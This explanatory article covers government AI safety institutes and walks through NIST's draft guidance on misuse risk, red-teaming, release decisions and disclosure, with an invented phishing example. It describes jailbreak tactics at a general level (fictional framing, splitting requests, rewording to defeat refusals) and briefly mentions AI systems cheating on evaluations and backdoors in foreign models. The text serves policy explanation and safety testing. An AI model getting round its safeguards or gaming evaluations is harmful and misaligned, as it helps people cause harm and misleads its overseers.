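# Government AI safety institutes and their guidance for developers on testing, red teaming and disclosure

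## What AI safety institutes are and why they write guidance

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and publishes guidance and research on their risks, usually without the power to regulate. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan set up a third in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the three and found that all were technical offices inside government, with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced systems and no authority over the companies that build them.

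The UK provided the model for AI safety institutes. In April 2023 its government created a Foundation Model Taskforce, which became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November, when the government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name and said its work would focus on crime and national security, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The UK and American institutes were the original two, and the UK's has always been the larger. Araujo and colleagues put its funding at about £100 million until 2030, compared with $10 million for the American institute in 2024/2025.

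The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, a regulator, crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards for manufacturers. An AI safety institute can run somewhat similar tests on AI models, but it needs the developer's consent to test most leading models, and it cannot block the release of a dangerous one. It doesn't need consent to test models that anyone can download, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the US institute evaluated in April 2026. The EU's AI Office enforces a statute, but the UK institute has no such power. Accounts of the institutes often blur this distinction. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), for instance, described the British and European bodies together as having established direct oversight of cutting-edge models.

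An institute also differs from a standards body. Organizations such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) write technical standards through negotiation among their members, a slow process that produces a text auditors can use to check a company. An institute's staff can write guidance, publish it, and change it when the technology changes. The US institute's current home page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the two jobs separately. The center develops guidelines and best practices, and it helps industry develop voluntary standards. Araujo and colleagues cite critics who think the division is less clear in practice and that institutes risk duplicating standards organizations' work.

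AI safety institutes test models, research testing methods and write guidance for developers. The US institute, for example, has assessed GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Its research blog includes an article on AI systems that cheat on evaluations. The guidance consists of recommendations based on what institute staff have learned, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

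An office with no powers writes recommendations partly because its small staff can test only a few models, while any developer can use a method it publishes. Guidance is also needed because some kinds of AI testing still have no accepted method. Sayash Kapoor, who researches the evaluation of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps without human prompting), told the Associated Press in November 2026 that no standard process exists for testing how safely agents act in the real world, even for booking a flight.

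### The terms that the guidance uses

A *foundation model* is a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. The language model behind a chatbot is an example, because it can draft a letter, write software and answer questions about chemistry. US documents often add the term "dual-use", meaning that the model's abilities could serve harmful purposes as well as good ones.

*Misuse risk* is the probability and severity of harm from people who deliberately use a model to do damage. The usual example is someone who asks a chatbot for help making a nerve agent. Guidance on misuse does not cover accidents, such as a chatbot giving a patient the wrong dose, though these may also do serious harm. A *safeguard* is a measure meant to prevent misuse, such as training the model to refuse the nerve agent request or installing a filter that blocks the answer before the user sees it.

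*Red teaming* is structured testing in which a team tries to defeat a system's safeguards or make it fail. The testers might present a request for help making a nerve agent as a scene in a novel, or break it into twenty harmless-looking questions, and record which attempts succeed.

A *benchmark evaluation* is an automated test that scores a model on a fixed set of tasks, much like a school exam. Scale AI built one called DualChem in partnership with the US institute. It has 600 dual-use chemistry questions, meaning that the answers could serve good or bad ends. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested about 30 models, which were generally about 50% accurate, with the best at roughly 67%. The models also answered most of the questions they had identified as potentially dual-use.

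Accuracy is evidence about what a model can do, while willingness to answer is evidence about its safeguards. Testers try to measure the two separately, because a model that refuses every dangerous question would look incapable even if it knew the answers. For this reason, developers frequently give the US institute models with reduced or removed safeguards, as NIST (2026) explained when it announced new testing agreements. The DualChem researchers also wanted to measure *uplift*, the help a model gives a user beyond what that person already knows.

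### One US institute, three names

The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) began as an office of about a dozen people inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and standards. President Biden gave it a detailed mandate a year later, in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He made it the government's primary point of contact with AI developers for voluntary testing before and after a model's release. He assigned it risks involving cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", and assigned nuclear risk to the Department of Energy. He also wanted the voluntary tests to address, as appropriate, risks to human rights and civil liberties, including discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression.

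The first renaming came under President Trump. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported that in May 2025 the administration was considering a name that kept the word "safety". In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a name without it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation under the guise of national security and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

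Reporters at the time found less change than the rhetoric suggested. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the body's primary role as "more or less the same", which was fair as far as testing was concerned. CAISI stayed inside NIST and remained industry's primary point of contact. It was still responsible for making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations and writing guidelines.

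The subject matter did change. Lutnick told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Autonomy and civil rights were no longer listed, although "such as" leaves some room for other risks. CAISI also took on new tasks: comparing American systems with those of adversaries, looking for backdoors in foreign models, and representing US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. For guidance, the change in listed risks matters more than the loss of the word "safety", because an institute is unlikely to write recommendations on risks that its superiors have taken off the list.

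The second renaming resulted from Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on September 29, 2026. The order directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in official communications. By October 12, press reports were calling the institute the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

In AI research, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses human ability in every domain. The executive order uses the term much more broadly. *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, a lawyers' summary on Mondaq, explains that the order adopts the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. This definition is broad enough to include a spam filter. The order asks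 for proposals for a new definition, but the scope of the law stays the same until Congress acts.

CAISSI's six tasks are almost word for word the ones Lutnick gave CAISI, with "SI" in place of "AI" and "NIST staff" in place of a named NIST laboratory. The chain of command shifted in the autumn of 2026. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

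*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a November Associated Press article that La Nación published in Argentina, cited two former officials who said that the White House had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The center still received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's budget. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, though it released new draft guidance for comment on November 24. Some critics feared that the White House could alter or mute its findings, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring more prominence and money. Both views are guesses, because the arrangement is only weeks old.

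### The orders behind the guidance

President Biden twice directed the government to write guidance for AI developers. Executive Order 14110, issued on October 30, 2023, gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST, 270 days to establish guidelines to enable developers to red-team their models, especially dual-use foundation models (section 4.1(a)(ii)). The order applied to NIST as a whole, and NIST's AI safety institute did not yet exist.

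Section 3.3(e)(ii) of the October 2024 memorandum named US AISI and gave it 180 days, until late April 2025, to issue guidance on how to test, evaluate and manage the risks of dual-use foundation models. The topics included how to measure capabilities relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and how to check whether safeguards work.

Both directives bound officials but placed no obligations on developers, and they lasted only as long as a president wanted them to. Before the inauguration, Shaw (2025) pointed out in *The National Security Memo on AI* that Trump could rescind the memorandum on his first day.

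Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, and three days later signed Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to start undoing the measures that had followed from the revoked order. The memorandum formally remained in place, past its own deadline for guidance, until June 2026, when Trump replaced it with a new national security memorandum on military and intelligence use of AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the replacement describes the old text as outdated and burdensome.

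Meanwhile, the administration had set out its own policy in *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025, whose three pillars were faster innovation, AI infrastructure and international AI diplomacy. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) describes the plan as the high point of a hands-off approach, and it did call for removing regulatory barriers in a race for global dominance. But it also recommended that CAISI lead the evaluation of frontier systems for national security risks, and that NIST publish guidelines to help federal agencies carry out their own evaluations. The emphasis had moved from telling developers how to test toward helping the government test, and the plan's recommendations had less force than an order with a deadline.

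NIST did not need either directive to keep writing guidance, because Congress has separately authorized its work on AI standards, and that authority outlasts any one president's orders. The institute lost a specific assignment and a deadline in 2025.

By mid-2026 the administration had grown more cautious, which Klare attributes partly to the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. An executive order of June 2 set up a framework under which developers may give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before wider release. Nothing in the order authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to a clause quoted by Tech Policy Press, although some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines.

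### From draft to law

An institute's recommendation can go through several stages before companies have to follow it, and most never become mandatory. It starts as a public draft, which the institute issues for comment. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, dated November 24, 2026, is an "initial public draft" open for comment until February 22. If the comments require large changes, the institute may issue a second draft.

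Final guidance is the text the institute settles on after the draft. It carries more authority than the draft because the institute has endorsed the wording, but it is just as voluntary. Technical standards, such as ISO's standard for AI management systems, come from standards bodies, which may borrow from the guidance. Standards are also usually voluntary, but their requirements are precise enough for an auditor to certify that a company meets them, and a customer can demand the certificate. Only laws are compulsory, and a legislature can either write its own requirements, as the EU has done, or refer in a statute to another body's guidance or standard, as some US states have done with NIST's work.

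Who issues guidance can matter as much as its formal status. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued a framework on banks' use of AI. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) classes it as a resource for examiners, not a source of enforceable standards. But examiners may refer to it when they next inspect a bank, so banks have good reason to read it closely. CAISSI has no examiners, so a developer that disregards its recommendations faces no inspection. Any influence its guidance has must come from its quality or from other people's decision to rely on it.

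NIST AI 800-1, the US institute's main document for developers, covers the misuse of foundation models and ranks lowest on this scale. US AISI issued its second public draft in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, and NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) set a March 15 deadline for public comments.

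## What the US draft on misuse risk asks developers to do

In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second public draft of NIST AI 800-1, NIST describes a procedure developers can follow to work out how people might misuse a new model, test whether they could, and decide whether to release it. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST still called the document a draft in a later concept paper on AI security.

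The procedure covers deliberate misuse that threatens public safety or national security. NIST's examples are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, child sexual abuse material, and intimate images of real people made without their consent. The procedure excludes small specialized models, because NIST's definition of a dual-use foundation model requires broad training data and at least tens of billions of parameters. It also generally excludes accidents, although in an appendix on chemical and biological risk NIST suggests that organizations may assess unintentional harm from researchers who lack safety expertise.

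The draft asks developers to count only *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools, including other AI models, already make possible. If a rival has already released a model that writes good phishing emails, a new model that writes equally good ones adds little phishing risk. A model's marginal risk could therefore fall from serious to minor within a year as other models are released. US AISI put more weight on marginal risk in this draft than in the first, according to its announcement, NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

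The guidance is mainly for a model's initial developer, the company that trains it, because that company knows the most about the model and can act earliest. NIST gives others smaller roles. Cloud companies can protect the model from theft, websites that host models can ban harmful uses, and businesses that build products on a model can add their own safeguards. Users can report misuse to the police or to AI incident databases.

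### Seven objectives and twenty practices

NIST organizes the guidance in four layers. An *objective* is an outcome the developer should aim for, and a *practice* is a suggested way to get there. Each practice comes with *recommendations* on how to do it well and *documentation*, a list of records that could show whether the developer followed the practice. For example, one practice under the objective of measuring misuse risk is to red-team the safeguards. Its recommendations include giving the red team a clearly defined task, and its documentation includes a description of the team's expertise and the time it had.

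| Objective | Practices |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify potential misuse risk | 1.1 Anticipate capabilities; 1.2 Create threat profiles; 1.3 Conduct risk assessments |
| 2. Plan to manage misuse risk | 2.1 Match capabilities to mitigations; 2.2 Establish an organizational plan |
| 3. Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary) | 3.1 Assess the risk from unauthorized access; 3.2 Maintain sufficient security |
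| 4. Measure misuse risk | 4.1 Evaluate capabilities; 4.2 Red-team safeguards |
| 5. Mitigate misuse risk before deployment | 5.1 Implement safeguards; 5.2 Assess the remaining risk; 5.3 Choose a deployment strategy |
| 6. Monitor and respond to misuse | 6.1 Monitor; 6.2 Respond to incidents; 6.3 Set up reporting channels; 6.4 Provide safe harbors for researchers; 6.5 Offer bounties |
| 7. Disclose misuse risk management practices | 7.1 Publish transparency reports; 7.2 Share information on practices; 7.3 Report incidents |

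A developer may replace any of these practices with its own. If it does, NIST suggests keeping equally detailed records and explaining why the replacement works at least as well. The recommendations also leave a lot to the developer's judgment, and 26 of the 94 begin with the word "Consider".

### Estimating the risk before the model exists

Objective 1 is to work out, before building a model, who might misuse it and how much harm they could do. Practice 1.1 is to forecast what the model will be able to do. NIST recommends basing the forecast on *proxy models*, which are models already in use that probably have similar capabilities. A company planning a new chatbot could look at its current one and its competitors'.

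The developer collects evidence on how often people misuse the proxy models, how useful the models are for dangerous tasks, and how well their safeguards work. Widely used and widely studied models are the best source, but much weaker or stronger ones can help too. If a weaker model already presents some danger, for example, the developer should give priority to measuring that danger in the new one. The developer can also let outside experts experiment with versions of the new model that are still in training. NIST wants developers with less certain forecasts to test more often during development and plan more safeguards. For this practice, the developer records which proxy models it used and how it expects the new model to differ from them.

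In Practice 1.2, the developer turns the forecast into a list of *threat profiles*. Each one describes who might misuse the model, what malicious task they would use it for, how they would use it, and how this would lead to harm. One profile might describe a criminal gang that wants to break into companies' computer systems by phishing. The gang has to research employees, write a convincing email to each, set up a fake login page, and use the stolen passwords before anyone notices. A chatbot could help a lot with the first two steps and perhaps less with the last. NIST recommends examining every step, because a model that helps with one may make little difference if another is the real obstacle.

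A developer may need several profiles for one capability. A criminal gang and a foreign government might both use a model to find software vulnerabilities, but with different aims and budgets. For biological weapons, NIST distinguishes states from three kinds of non-state actor: an organized violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. Developers mainly need detailed profiles when a model might give malicious actors chemical or biological capabilities they don't already have. The developer keeps the list of profiles, an explanation of how it chose them and why they are sufficient, and a plan for updating them.

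Under Practice 1.3, the developer assesses the risk of each profile by estimating how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. NIST suggests considering both numerical and descriptive estimates if possible. The developer should consider how many people might attempt the harm, their motives, the physical materials they would need, and how well society could defend itself. It should also compare the model with the tools those people already have.

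In an appendix on hacking, NIST gives two ways to calculate marginal risk. For a rare disaster, it multiplies the impact by the increase in likelihood. To illustrate with invented numbers, if an attack on a power grid would cost $10 billion and a model raised its annual probability from 1.0% to 1.1%, the marginal risk would be $10 million a year.

For common crimes, where nobody can estimate the probability of each event, the developer can start from the harm the crime already causes and ask how much the model would increase it. NIST describes three ways a model could do this. *Automation* lets each attacker attempt more attacks, *attainment* makes each attack more likely to succeed, and *accessibility* lets more people attempt them. In NIST's example, a model automates a task that takes 20% of an attacker's time. The attacker could then make 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many attacks, so the marginal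 risk is 25% of the baseline.

NIST cautions that the real relationship is unlikely to be so simple. The increase could be smaller if the extra targets are harder to break into, or larger if cheap attacks attract new attackers. NIST acknowledges that there is no consensus yet on the best method.

The draft asks developers to keep each assessment and, where they can, compare their past predictions about proxy models with what happened. This comparison could be one of the procedure's most useful records, because a developer that has never checked its forecasts has little reason to trust new ones.

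### Planning and security

Objective 2 is to plan for worrying capabilities before they appear. For each one it expects, the developer chooses mitigations and explains why they should be enough (Practice 2.1). It also draws up a plan for security, safeguard research, testing and release decisions, with concrete steps to take if the mitigations prove inadequate (Practice 2.2).

NIST tells developers to weigh costs and benefits and to judge the risk against their own *risk tolerance*, the amount of risk an organization is willing to accept. It does not say how much risk is acceptable, so two companies could follow the guidance, find the same risk, and make opposite decisions. It adds that an organization's tolerance may change over time, for instance if the expected benefits of the model increase.

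Objective 3 applies only if a stolen copy of the model would be dangerous. Anyone who steals the model's *weights*, the numbers it learns in training, can run it without the developer's filters. NIST recommends assessing the motivation and skill of potential thieves, including employees, and hiring testers to attempt a break-in (Practice 3.1). The developer should then adopt security measures that match the risk, such as limiting which staff can reach the weights or requiring two people to approve access (Practice 3.2).

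Practice 3.2 also contains one of the document's firmest recommendations. A developer that relies on secrecy to prevent a model's misuse should build the model only after sufficiently reducing the risk of theft, and should adjust or halt development if it learns that the risk has grown.

### Testing what the model can do

Practice 4.1 is to evaluate the model before release on the capabilities that matter for the threat profiles. NIST recommends testing during training, after training, and again once the model is part of a product. Developers can start with quick automated tests and stop there if the results show that the model lacks a dangerous capability. If the results are inconclusive or worrying, developers should use slower, more precise tests.

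Simple tests are most useful for ruling out a danger. If a model can't find a security flaw in ten lines of code, it probably can't find one in an operating system, but it may pass the easy test and still fail the hard one. Simple tests are becoming less useful in biology because they can't rule out a danger in models that pass them, and NIST notes that leading models often match human experts on the simpler tasks.

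More realistic tests are harder to run, and some would be dangerous in themselves. No developer should find out whether its chatbot can help make a bioweapon by having someone make one. NIST describes several substitutes, including:

- a safe proxy task, such as making a harmless virus with technical characteristics similar to a dangerous one's
- a single difficult step from the dangerous process
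- a different task that calls for similar skills

The further the substitute is from the real thing, the weaker the evidence.

For chemical and biological risk, NIST considers uplift studies generally more reliable than expert opinion about a model's answers, because they measure what people can accomplish with the model's help. One group attempts a task with the model and another attempts it without. The groups have to be large enough to rule out a worrying difference, and participants in different groups must not share information. NIST also suggests looking closely at the best performers, because the average result could hide the danger of a model that barely helps the average novice but turns one in fifty into a competent virologist.

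Developers can also compare the new model with a better understood one. In NIST's example, laboratory studies have found that model A gives "sufficient uplift" for making a virus, and a developer judges model B to be a manageable risk because it scores much lower on questions about laboratory problems. This inference is risky because B could be much weaker than A and still be dangerous if A gives far more help than an attacker needs. The inference is stronger when the studies found that A did not help enough.

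NIST wants testers to get the best performance they can from the model, a practice evaluators call *elicitation*. A model may fail a hacking test with only a basic prompt but pass with better instructions, a code debugger and some extra training. If an attacker could put in more effort than the testers did, the developer should account for the gap when interpreting the results. The developer should also keep test questions out of the training data, because a model that has seen the answers will look more capable than it is. It should also compare test results with how proxy models have behaved in the real world.

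For Practice 4.1, NIST asks developers to keep records of the tasks used for each threat profile, the results, and a representative sample of the test data. The records should describe the method in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. NIST also asks for an analysis of how the tasks relate to the misuse they represent, with its uncertainties and limitations.

### Red-teaming the safeguards

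Practice 4.2 is to have a red team try to get past the safeguards. NIST makes nine recommendations, two of which concern the team's task. The team should attempt a specific misuse in realistic conditions, or a proxy task that is no harder, because failure at a harder task is weak evidence that the safeguards would prevent the real misuse. The team also needs a clear goal, a measure of success, and an incentive to succeed.

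NIST asks developers to choose red-teamers who are likely to succeed. The qualities it lists are relevant expertise, independence from the developer, a diversity of perspectives, and no incentives that conflict with the job. An employee whose bonus depends on the release date, for example, would have a conflicting incentive.

Even a good red team has less time than a determined attacker, who may have months. NIST recommends comparing the team's skills, resources and time with the attacker's and making up for any shortfall, for example by giving the team greater access to the model or splitting a complex task into parts. The team should know at least as much about the model as an attacker could, and the developer should disclose what it has not told the team about the safeguards.

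Red-teamers may have to break the developer's rules, for example by repeatedly asking a chatbot how to make a nerve agent. Users who did this would normally lose their accounts, so NIST suggests that developers waive the terms of service and legal liability for red-teamers.

Under the draft, developers should consider every level of access an attacker might have, from sending requests over the internet to holding the model's code and weights, and find the lowest level at which the red team succeeds. They should also consider testing the model without safeguards, with safeguards, and as part of a finished product. Comparing the first two results shows whether the safeguards reduce the red team's success rate.

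The last recommendation is that developers consider whether they would hear of a working trick before the public does, and how quickly they could fix the problem. Once someone posts such a trick online, attackers with no skill can copy it.

For each red-team exercise, the draft asks the developer to record the risk it addressed, the team's goal, its members and their expertise, and the resources, access and time they had. The developer should also summarize how far the team succeeded, including the team's own view of the outcome. These details help readers interpret the result, since a team's failure after three months is stronger evidence of safety than a failure after two afternoons.

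### Deciding whether to release

Objective 5 connects the tests to the release decision. The developer should put safeguards in place that are proportionate to the risk and have evidence that they work before relying on them (Practice 5.1). NIST lists many options, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering out suspicious requests, and giving a few vetted users access first.

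Practice 5.2 is to estimate the *residual risk*, the misuse risk that remains with the safeguards in place. This risk depends on the model and on how the developer releases it. A model available to a million people will have more users who want to misuse it than one available to a hundred vetted laboratories. Developers who add safeguards at this stage should consider repeating the red-team exercise, because the earlier results came from a system without those safeguards. Developers also record the level of access for each planned release and the risk they have assessed.

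Under Practice 5.3, a developer that can't adequately manage the residual risk should decide whether to modify or delay the release. It could add safeguards, take more time to better estimate the risk, or release the model to fewer people. NIST also says, in its list of example mitigations, that delaying development of the model may be appropriate if no practical safeguard is enough.

NIST also suggests leaving a *margin of safety*, a buffer between the risk the developer has estimated and the risk it expects in the real world. Attackers will keep learning how to use the model and defeat its safeguards after release, so an estimate that was right at first may soon be too low. The buffer should be larger when the potential harm is more severe or less certain. There is also a good case for a large buffer when a developer publishes a model's weights because, as NIST points out, the developer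 has very few ways to undo such a release, though NIST doesn't state this as a rule.

The developer then records why it decided that it had managed the risk adequately. Nobody outside the company has to agree.

### A worked example

The following example applies the procedure to phishing, using invented numbers. Suppose criminals run 10,000 phishing campaigns a year against a country's businesses, and 2.0% succeed with the tools the criminals already have. With the new model, 2.5% would succeed.

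| Quantity | Invented value | Practice that supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns per year | 10,000 | 1.2 and 1.3 |
| Successes without the model | 2.0%, or 200 | 1.3 |
| Successes with the model and no safeguards | 2.5%, or 250 | 1.1 as a forecast, then 4.1 as a test result |
| Marginal harm | 250 − 200 = 50 | 1.3, updated with results from 4.1 |
| Share of the extra successes that safeguards stop | 60%, or 30 | 4.2, as evidence for 5.1 |
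| Residual marginal harm | 50 − 30 = 20 | 5.2 |

The safeguards can prevent only the 50 extra successes, because the other 200 would happen even if the developer never released the model.

Every input is uncertain. The number of campaigns and the 2.0% success rate would come from crime reports and security companies, which miss attacks that nobody noticed or reported. Where good data is lacking, NIST suggests combining estimates from independent experts. The baseline also has to include rival models, so it could change between the assessment and the release.

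The 2.5% is harder to establish. NIST says automated tests are less mature for social engineering (tricking people rather than computers) because they have to account for human reactions. A developer could instead send volunteers simulated phishing emails, some written with the model and some without. But the difference to detect is only half a percentage point. With 1,000 attempts in each group, the margin of error would be about 1.3 percentage points, so the results could easily suggest that the model does nothing or that it doubles the success rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, the developer would need about 14,000 attempts in each group.

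The 60% is probably the weakest number, because a red team measures how often it gets past the safeguards, and the developer has to convert that rate into crimes prevented. Suppose the model refuses 60% of phishing requests. If each attempt were independent, a criminal who reworded the request and tried three times would get through 78% of the time. As NIST points out, criminals can also present a phishing email as ordinary business correspondence. A filter that blocked all such requests would also block honest salespeople.

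These uncertainties multiply. If the true increase in the success rate were between 0.2 and 1.0 percentage points, and the safeguards stopped between 30% and 90% of the extra successes, the residual harm would be between 2 and 70 successful campaigns, a wide range around the estimate of 20.

The example also assumes that the number of campaigns stays the same. If the model saved criminals 20% of their time, as in NIST's illustration of automation, they could run 12,500 campaigns. At a 2.5% success rate, about 313 would succeed, 113 more than the baseline. Safeguards that stopped 60% of those extra successes would leave 45, more than twice the original answer.

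Suppose the developer decides to tolerate at most 30 extra successes a year. An estimate of 20 is within that limit, but if the developer doubles it as a margin of safety, the result is 40, and it should modify or delay the release under Practice 5.3. Better safeguards might bring the figure back within the limit. If they stopped 80% of the extra successes, 10 would remain, and doubling that gives 20. The decision therefore depends largely on the tolerance and the margin, both of which the developer chooses.

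A full assessment would also estimate the harm from each success, since twenty stolen email passwords do far less harm than twenty hospital shutdowns. NIST recommends counting the money stolen, indirect losses such as sales lost while systems are down, and the cost of defenses.

### After the release

Objective 6 is to watch for misuse once people are using the model. NIST recommends automated detection followed by human checks (Practice 6.1), a plan for responding to incidents, with drills if the risk justifies them (6.2), and channels through which employees and the public can report problems (6.3). In the phishing example, the developer might find criminals sending thousands of similar requests from linked accounts. It could then close the accounts and correct its estimate of 20.

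Monitoring is much harder for a model that people run on their own computers. The developer can't see their requests, so it has to rely on news reports, online forums, security advisories and the websites that host the model.

NIST also wants outsiders to look for flaws. Practice 6.4 is to publish a *safe harbor* policy, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test the model in good faith and follow the developer's rules for reporting flaws. Practice 6.5 is to pay people who find flaws, as software companies do for security bugs.

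### What developers should disclose

Objective 7 has three practices, each for a different audience. Practice 7.1 is to publish regular transparency reports for the public. NIST recommends that they contain:

- the methods and results of tests from before and after release
- the safeguards, and how they differ between the channels through which people can get the model
- relevant facts about the training data, such as its sources and what the developer filtered out
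- the steps that companies building on the model should take
- how the developer assesses risk and makes release decisions

NIST says the developer should update the report regularly, for instance with each major version of the model. It also suggests following the public commitments AI companies have already made, such as those to the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024. Many developers already publish a *system card*, a report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. NIST mentions system cards as one place to describe chemical and biological tests.

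Practice 7.2 is to share more detailed information with other developers and with companies that use the model. NIST recommends sharing at least as much as each practice's documentation list calls for, which would include threat profiles and red-team results. Developers could then build a shared set of threat profiles instead of each starting from scratch. The only documentation listed for this practice is a summary of who received information and what kind.

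Practice 7.3 is to report incidents of misuse. The developer decides which kinds of events to report, puts verified reports in a standard format, and shares them with incident databases, other developers and similar bodies. It also documents the process, including an example of a reportable incident and who would receive the report. NIST sets no deadline and names no government office to receive the reports. A company that defined a reportable incident very narrowly could follow the practice and report almost nothing.

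All three practices have exceptions for dangerous information. A detailed account of how a model helped someone get around the screening of DNA orders would be useful to both safety researchers and terrorists. In the appendix on chemical and biological risk, NIST suggests that developers could publish their general method, the broad categories of attacker, and how they chose their experts. They may need to keep detailed scenarios, the risk estimates for them, and information about specific pathogens within a limited group, so the public may learn how a developer assessed these risks without learning what it found. For hacking, by contrast, NIST encourages developers to publish the whole risk analysis where possible.

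Other records are for internal use only. Under Practice 6.3, the developer lists possible limitations of its tests and safeguards, weaknesses in its risk management, and errors it has found in its own disclosures. This would be among the most valuable information for an outside critic, but NIST doesn't ask the developer to publish the list itself.

### Seven problems that NIST admits

Before setting out the objectives, NIST lists seven problems with managing misuse risk and says the methods are still "nascent". It accepts that developers may not be able to achieve some objectives fully, in which case the practices should at least bring them closer.

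Misuse is hard to forecast because foundation models are general-purpose, so people may use them in ways the developer never thought of. Developers won't test for a threat they haven't profiled. Dangerous capabilities are also hard to predict. More data, computing power and parameters tend to improve a model, but NIST says it is uncertain how they affect any particular capability.

A model is also only one part of the risk. An attacker may still need a laboratory, materials or a way to deliver a weapon, and existing controls on these may matter more than anything the developer does. This is a reason not to treat a model's high score on a chemistry test as a measure of danger. It also means a proper assessment requires knowledge of terrorism, policing and supply chains, which software companies don't usually have.

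Testers can't easily imitate a real attacker's time, resources and specialist knowledge, and realistic imitation may be unethical or too dangerous. Results also may not generalize. For example, NIST says an inexpensive early test may suggest a dangerous capability that more realistic tests fail to confirm. Tests can also miss a dangerous capability if testers don't draw out the model's full abilities. Some tests need scarce expertise, particularly on chemical and biological weapons, where governments and other organizations may guard the relevant information closely. NIST encourages developers to work with government agencies on these risks, but the draft contains no formal procedure for getting their help.

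The seventh problem is that safeguards are often brittle, and there are few good ways to test whether they would work in real use. NIST says that models trained to refuse a harmful request will often comply if someone rewords it or adds extra text. In the phishing example, one such rewording posted on a public forum could reduce the 60% to almost nothing overnight.

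## US guidance on benchmarks, statistics and incidents

Several of the problems NIST admits in its misuse draft involve measurement. Since 2025 the US institute has written mostly about measurement problems, and much less about what developers should do with the results.

The change in the institute's guidance followed its instructions. In January 2025, NIST said that US AISI published "risk-based mitigation guidelines", and the misuse draft was the only one it listed. Five months later, Commerce Secretary Lutnick told the renamed institute, CAISI, to write guidelines to "measure and improve the security of AI systems", in NIST's words. In early 2026, CAISI released three documents in the same numbered series as the misuse draft. NIST AI 800-2 covers running benchmark evaluations, 800-3 the statistics, and 800-4 monitoring AI systems after release.

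### Deciding what to measure

NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, is an initial public draft from January 30, 2026. CAISI wrote it mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems at developers, companies that use the models, or outside testing firms. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices reflect CAISI's experience testing leading models with American companies. They cover three stages: defining the objective and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results.

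CAISI wants evaluators to begin by documenting what they are trying to measure and how they will use the result (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*). Suppose a bank wants to know whether a model can find security flaws in its software. "Good at security" is too vague to test, so the bank might settle on "finds flaws in code of the kind we write, without hints". This definition excludes explaining flaws that someone else has found.

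The intended use affects the choice of measure. A bank comparing two products probably cares about typical performance, but someone assessing a severe danger may want to know the most a model can do. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's statement that "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior". CAISI treats measuring worst-case behavior as an emerging practice.

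The evaluator then chooses a benchmark and records what it measures and whether that is the thing of interest or only a proxy. A set of real programs with known flaws would be a fairly direct test for the bank. A multiple-choice exam on computer security would be a proxy, because a model could answer textbook questions correctly and still miss a flaw in a real program.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science covers this choice in more detail in *Best Practice* (July 2026), a guide for outside testing firms that builds on the CAISI draft. The Network has ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU. The guide advises evaluators to read some of the test questions themselves where they can, and to check that the difficulty is right. If every leading model scores 98%, the benchmark is too easy to compare them. A human score on the same questions also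 helps, since 10% could be poor or excellent depending on how hard the questions are.

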